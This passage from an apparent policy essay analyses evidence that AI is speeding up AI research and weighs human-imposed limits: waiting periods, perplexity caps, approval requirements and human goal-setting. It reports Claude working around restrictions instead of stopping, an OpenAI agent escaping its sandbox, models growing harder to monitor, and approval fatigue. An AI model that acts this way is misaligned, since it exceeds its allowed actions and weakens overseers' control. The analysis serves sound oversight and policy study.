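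METR's finding is therefore also evidence about σ. If AI really made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, and Anthropic's compute for experiments grew no faster than before, then σ can't be as low as 0.5. This would be more direct evidence than the estimates from companies' wages and chip prices, which ranged from about 0 to 2.58. But the argument fails if Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute, because researchers working twice as fast with twice the usual compute could double research output whatever the value of σ.

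A low σ would also limit what comes next. Suppose AI's speed-up of researchers grew from tenfold to a hundredfold while compute stayed on its old path. For σ between 0.83 and 1, research output would only about double or triple, and meanwhile ideas would become harder to find. Cotra's subtitle says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation holds only if AI's help keeps growing fast enough to overcome both effects.

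### Did compute do part of the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training models, but experiments are another matter. In Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. He uses a model by Greenblatt:

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

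If AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and the company gives them 2.5 times as much compute, progress is 2.5 times as fast. Without the extra compute, researchers would have to be 5.3 times as productive for the same speedup. With the extra compute, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for compute, with the other 20 percent due to other factors.

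Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from a record of what Anthropic did. A comment by one of its researchers supports him. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's argument, quotes the researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The argument's main weakness is that extra compute may become more expensive as a company uses more of it, especially if it must take chips from paying customers. The company would then add less compute, and AI would account for more of the speedup. According to the summary, AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

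The two shares partly measure different things. If Anthropic added compute only because AI had made it worthwhile, the acceleration would not have happened without AI, and METR's 80 percent could be right. But self-sustaining acceleration has to happen without extra outside inputs, such as chips. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is therefore more useful for judging whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, and it makes the feedback look weaker.

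### Did Anthropic just catch up?

A more sceptical explanation is that progress sped up because of reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, commenting on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), notes that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, around the time it introduced such models. Nobody attributed that change to coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each company has sped up about twofold once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

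This explanation fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers, since an acceleration that OpenAI had already gone through would look smaller in the combined data. It is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed a lot to the acceleration in late 2025. It doesn't explain as well why most of the METR team, with access to internal data, thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026. The similarity between the two speed-ups isn't strong evidence of a common cause, because two companies can double their pace for different reasons.

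Another LessWrong user, dprkay, suggests a compromise in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). After redrawing METR's graph in several ways, dprkay found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the data well. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Mythos models are larger than the Opus models before them, so their size could explain the jump, and the use of Mythos inside the company could explain the faster pace afterwards.

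Future scores should help to distinguish these explanations. After a one-time benefit from reinforcement learning, progress would continue at the new pace or slow down, while strong feedback from AI would speed it up again. On Epoch's index, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and self-sustaining acceleration would curve upwards. Nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores as roughly straight before and after the change, but a gentle curve would be hard to see in the roughly one year of data since then.

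The assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

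METR has reviewed the parts of two of Anthropic's own reports that cover whether automated research creates a risk of catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing answer to one question as negative. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in important fields. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

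By the next report, that possibility had become the main issue. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra summarises the two conditions:

1. Progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

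The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

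Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. All of these estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the first condition can't give a precise date. The second condition is harder to judge. If Tadepalli is right about compute, AI's own contribution would be well short of a doubling, even if overall progress is twice as fast.

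Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster.

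### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Public counts of discoveries would be a useful check on figures that only Anthropic can see. METR's *Notes* describe an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. These records are not redacted and do not rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. However, they are only indirect evidence about AI research, because models that find more software flaws or prove more theorems may not help anyone build a better model. The counts may also rise because people are looking harder. The study predates the large collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October.

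Algorithms are the closest of the three fields to AI research, but even there the number of discoveries is a poor measure of their value. One new optimizer as useful as Muon could matter more than dozens of small adjustments to a training program. Public records also omit what companies keep secret, and companies have the most reason to hide improvements that give them an advantage.

Figures from other companies measure different things. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures how much its researchers use agents, not how much faster its models improve. Google's gains from AlphaEvolve, such as the 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time, are real, but each concerns a single system. To compare the companies, METR would need scores for OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models and the dates when staff began using them, as it had at Anthropic. It would also need to know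 how much compute researchers had for experiments each month, because Tadepalli's objection depends on that figure.

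## Can people set the limit by choosing how much agency and compute to hand over?

A shortage of chips would slow automated AI research whether or not anyone wanted that. A company can also slow it on purpose, by reserving decisions for its staff or delaying a training run. Leading AI companies began doing both in the second half of 2026, and their executives proposed rules that would require others to do the same.

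### Limits that nobody chose

Agency and compute each have limits of both kinds:

| | Limits from nature or engineering | Limits that people impose |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Models are still poor at choosing research goals | A company bars agents from the live internet, or requires a person's approval |
| Compute | Factories and power grids can supply only so many working chips | A company delays a training run |

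Anthropic lists several limits of the first kind that could stall the current trend. Chip production, electricity grids or the connections between chips may not grow fast enough, and more compute and data may be unable to produce the judgement of a great researcher. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off so far.

Adding researchers may also bring smaller gains because there is less left to discover. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Dario Amodei's estimate that human researchers at one company improve efficiency by about 400 percent a year. If gains grew in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would improve it by 4,000 percent a year. The essay argues that this is unlikely, since people may already have found most of the practical improvements, and describes cases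 in which the yearly gain rises to only 800 or 480 percent.

The same essay points out that as long as compute is scarce, somebody has to decide which research gets it. Those decisions involve bureaucracy and office politics, which seem much harder to automate than coding. Scarcity therefore lets people regularly steer the research, unless they let AI allocate the compute too.

Imposing a limit on AI agents barely slows progress while a natural limit, such as their own lack of skill, restricts them more. A company that forbids agents to choose research goals loses almost nothing if they would choose badly anyway. If they become good at it, the same rule could set the company back by months, and the company will be tempted to drop the rule as soon as it begins to have an effect.

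### What companies took back in 2026

Several incidents led companies to delegate less. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

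This restricts the methods an agent can use, while its goals and running time can stay the same. It makes testing safer but less realistic, so Anthropic has less evidence for deciding how much to delegate later. If an agent behaves differently on the live web than in an imitation of it, the company is now less likely to find out before someone uses the agent for real work.

OpenAI also restricted compute in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped its isolated environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But pausing some models doesn't necessarily slow research as a whole. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, experiments on other models soon took up most of the chips.

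Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

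### A wait before each model helps build the next

Calls for a more general slowdown had grown during the year. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their successors. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

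In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported him, while policymakers were divided.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He instead outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of progress.

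Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. This limits agency, since the company could build the model but not yet let it work on a successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer over time.

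Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse.

The more a new model would speed up a company's researchers, the more time they lose by waiting to use it. Suppose they wait 60 days for a model that would make them 20 percent more productive. In those 60 days, they do work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so they lose 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their productivity, they lose 30 days. The company loses time this way again with each new model.

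The wait would also stop the feedback loop from getting shorter than 60 days. This limit hardly matters if a new model arrives every six months, but if one arrived every month, two more would come out before each could help with research. Amodei compares the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rod, and it would restrain a runaway acceleration more than it would slow research at its present pace. But in Gould and Bostock's forecast, which extends to superintelligence, the total delay was still only four months. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they conclude that his proposal in its current form would not provide that much time.

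The figure comes from one model of how AI might take off, and developers would give up more by waiting if successive AI models differed more. Besides slowing development, a two-month wait could give evaluators time to examine a model before it worked on its successor, which may be more useful than having the same time at another point.

### A limit on capability, measured by perplexity

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* that people should limit capability directly, by deciding how capable superintelligence may become relative to humans. According to Constantin's summary, the limits can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company must show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a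 company that ignored it.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the right token a probability of one eighth, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight possibilities. Better models have lower perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains the choice of this measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most other techniques in AI development only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He published OpenAI's figures even though competitors can see from them where the company stands.

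Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a yardstick because it also reflects better algorithms. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point, and a disclosure from Anthropic supports it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. A cap on training compute at that level would have allowed all of those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

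Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures too. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives the numbers for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
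|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. On Epoch's version of the index, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. If Anthropic's version has a similar scale, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is what almost five doublings of compute would add, but it does not appear in the loss.

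凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the other two problems. A company could avoid the limit with almost no effort by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. And companies that had to restrict pretraining would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some of the recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the time to find better training methods.

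Kaplan would therefore track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to measure. When METR studied that speedup at Anthropic, its estimates of the overall pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Loss is more precise, and Kaplan thinks it gives a lower bound on capability. A low loss could therefore be a good reason to examine a model closely, but a model shouldn't be let through just because its loss is high.

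Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) suggests that monitoring is already getting harder. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading it. A company would therefore have to test its monitoring again on each new model, even if it could monitor the last one.

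### Competition and the charge of regulatory capture

A company that delegates more may get better models sooner, which puts pressure on its rivals to delegate more too. OpenAI cites this pressure in arguing for shared rules, which would keep cautious companies from falling behind. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but proposes a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90, and the same pressure may explain the difference. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

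Amodei replies that competition can also spread good practices. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This can work for practices that applicants know about, but it works less well for how a company uses models internally, which outsiders can't see. Evaluators with the same access as employees would help, and Kaplan also wants outside auditors to check the measurements.

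Rules in one country would not bind companies elsewhere. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while maintaining its controls on chip exports. Those controls let the United States limit Chinese companies' compute.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He means that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge is more plausible for audits and risk assessments, because large companies can afford the fixed costs more easily than small ones. It is less plausible for the waiting period, which would mostly affect the leading companies and could help others catch up if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, which a company seeking lenient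 rules would be unlikely to request. Lawmakers could address much of the objection by exempting smaller developers from the expensive requirements.

### When approval becomes a formality

A limit on agency that requires a person to approve an agent's actions can fail even when everyone obeys it. Suppose an agent asks for approval every five minutes. In an eight-hour day it makes 96 requests, so someone supervising ten agents gets 960 and has 30 seconds for each. If the supervisor needs two minutes to understand a request, either three quarters of the requests have to wait or the supervisor approves most of them without understanding them.

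Mitchell and colleagues describe the usual outcome as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents to do more of what a tired person lets through.

Suggested remedies include interfaces that deliberately slow people down at important moments, rotating supervisors, teaching them to recognise fatigue, and having them regularly practise the work to keep up their skills. All of these reduce the time that agents save. A company could reduce this delay by requiring approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse. Large training runs are good candidates for approval because they are few and expensive, and somebody has to assign the chips anyway. A person can spend a week on such a decision without holding up the agents' other work.

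### Would keeping people in charge of goals slow progress?

Anthropic thinks setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work in AI research. Great new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic concludes that progress would still accelerate even if Claude never learned to choose good directions, because people could spend most of their time choosing them while Claude did the rest.

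The size of the acceleration depends on how much work people keep. If people do a share d of the work at their old speed, and AI does the rest s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (d + (1 − d) / s)

The table adds a case in which people also keep reviewing, which I assume takes another 15 percent of the work.

| Work that people keep | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is infinitely fast |
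|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 100× | No ceiling |
| Goals, at 5% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| Goals, at 9% | 5.5× | 10× | 11× |
| Goals and review, at 20% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |

Anthropic is right that research could become much faster with people in charge of goals. But as AI improves, keeping them in charge sacrifices a larger share of the possible speed-up. If setting goals is 5 percent of the work, leaving it to people reduces a tenfold speed-up by about a third and a hundredfold one by more than four fifths. Human review slows research even more, so companies will probably be tempted to hand review over to AI first. The formula somewhat exaggerates these losses, because people can plan the next project while agents work on the current one.

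A shortage of compute further reduces the gain from handing all the work to AI. Suppose labour and compute have equal weights, compute is fixed, and AI works 100 times as fast as people. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, full delegation would multiply research output by 10, while having people set the goals, at 5 percent of the work, would multiply it by about 4. If σ is 0.5, the multiples are 1.98 and 1.89, a difference of about 5 percent. The harder it is to replace compute, the less a company gains by removing people, so anyone who expects chips to be the main bottleneck has little reason to let AI choose the goals.

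The single-digit share is Anthropic's judgement rather than a measurement, and the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance. A research leader may need an afternoon to choose a direction that then occupies a thousand agents for a month. Making the agents wait for that choice is worthwhile if people choose better than AI, but if AI chooses better, keeping people in charge sets research back by more than the table shows.

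In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta propose a way to reduce the conflict. They want developers to build AI specifically to do research with people, from first ideas to experiments, instead of aiming for AI that improves itself. They expect this to be safer, and also faster because full autonomy may take a long time to achieve. In the formula, AI would then speed up people's share of the work too. If it helped them choose goals twice as fast, their 5 percent of the work would take as long as 2.5 percent did before, and the ceiling would rise from 20 to 40.

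This is an argument for a research programme, not evidence that the programme works. If an AI system compares possible directions and recommends one, people could end up approving goals out of habit too. A company could check for this by recording how often its researchers reject the recommended direction, and how those projects turn out.
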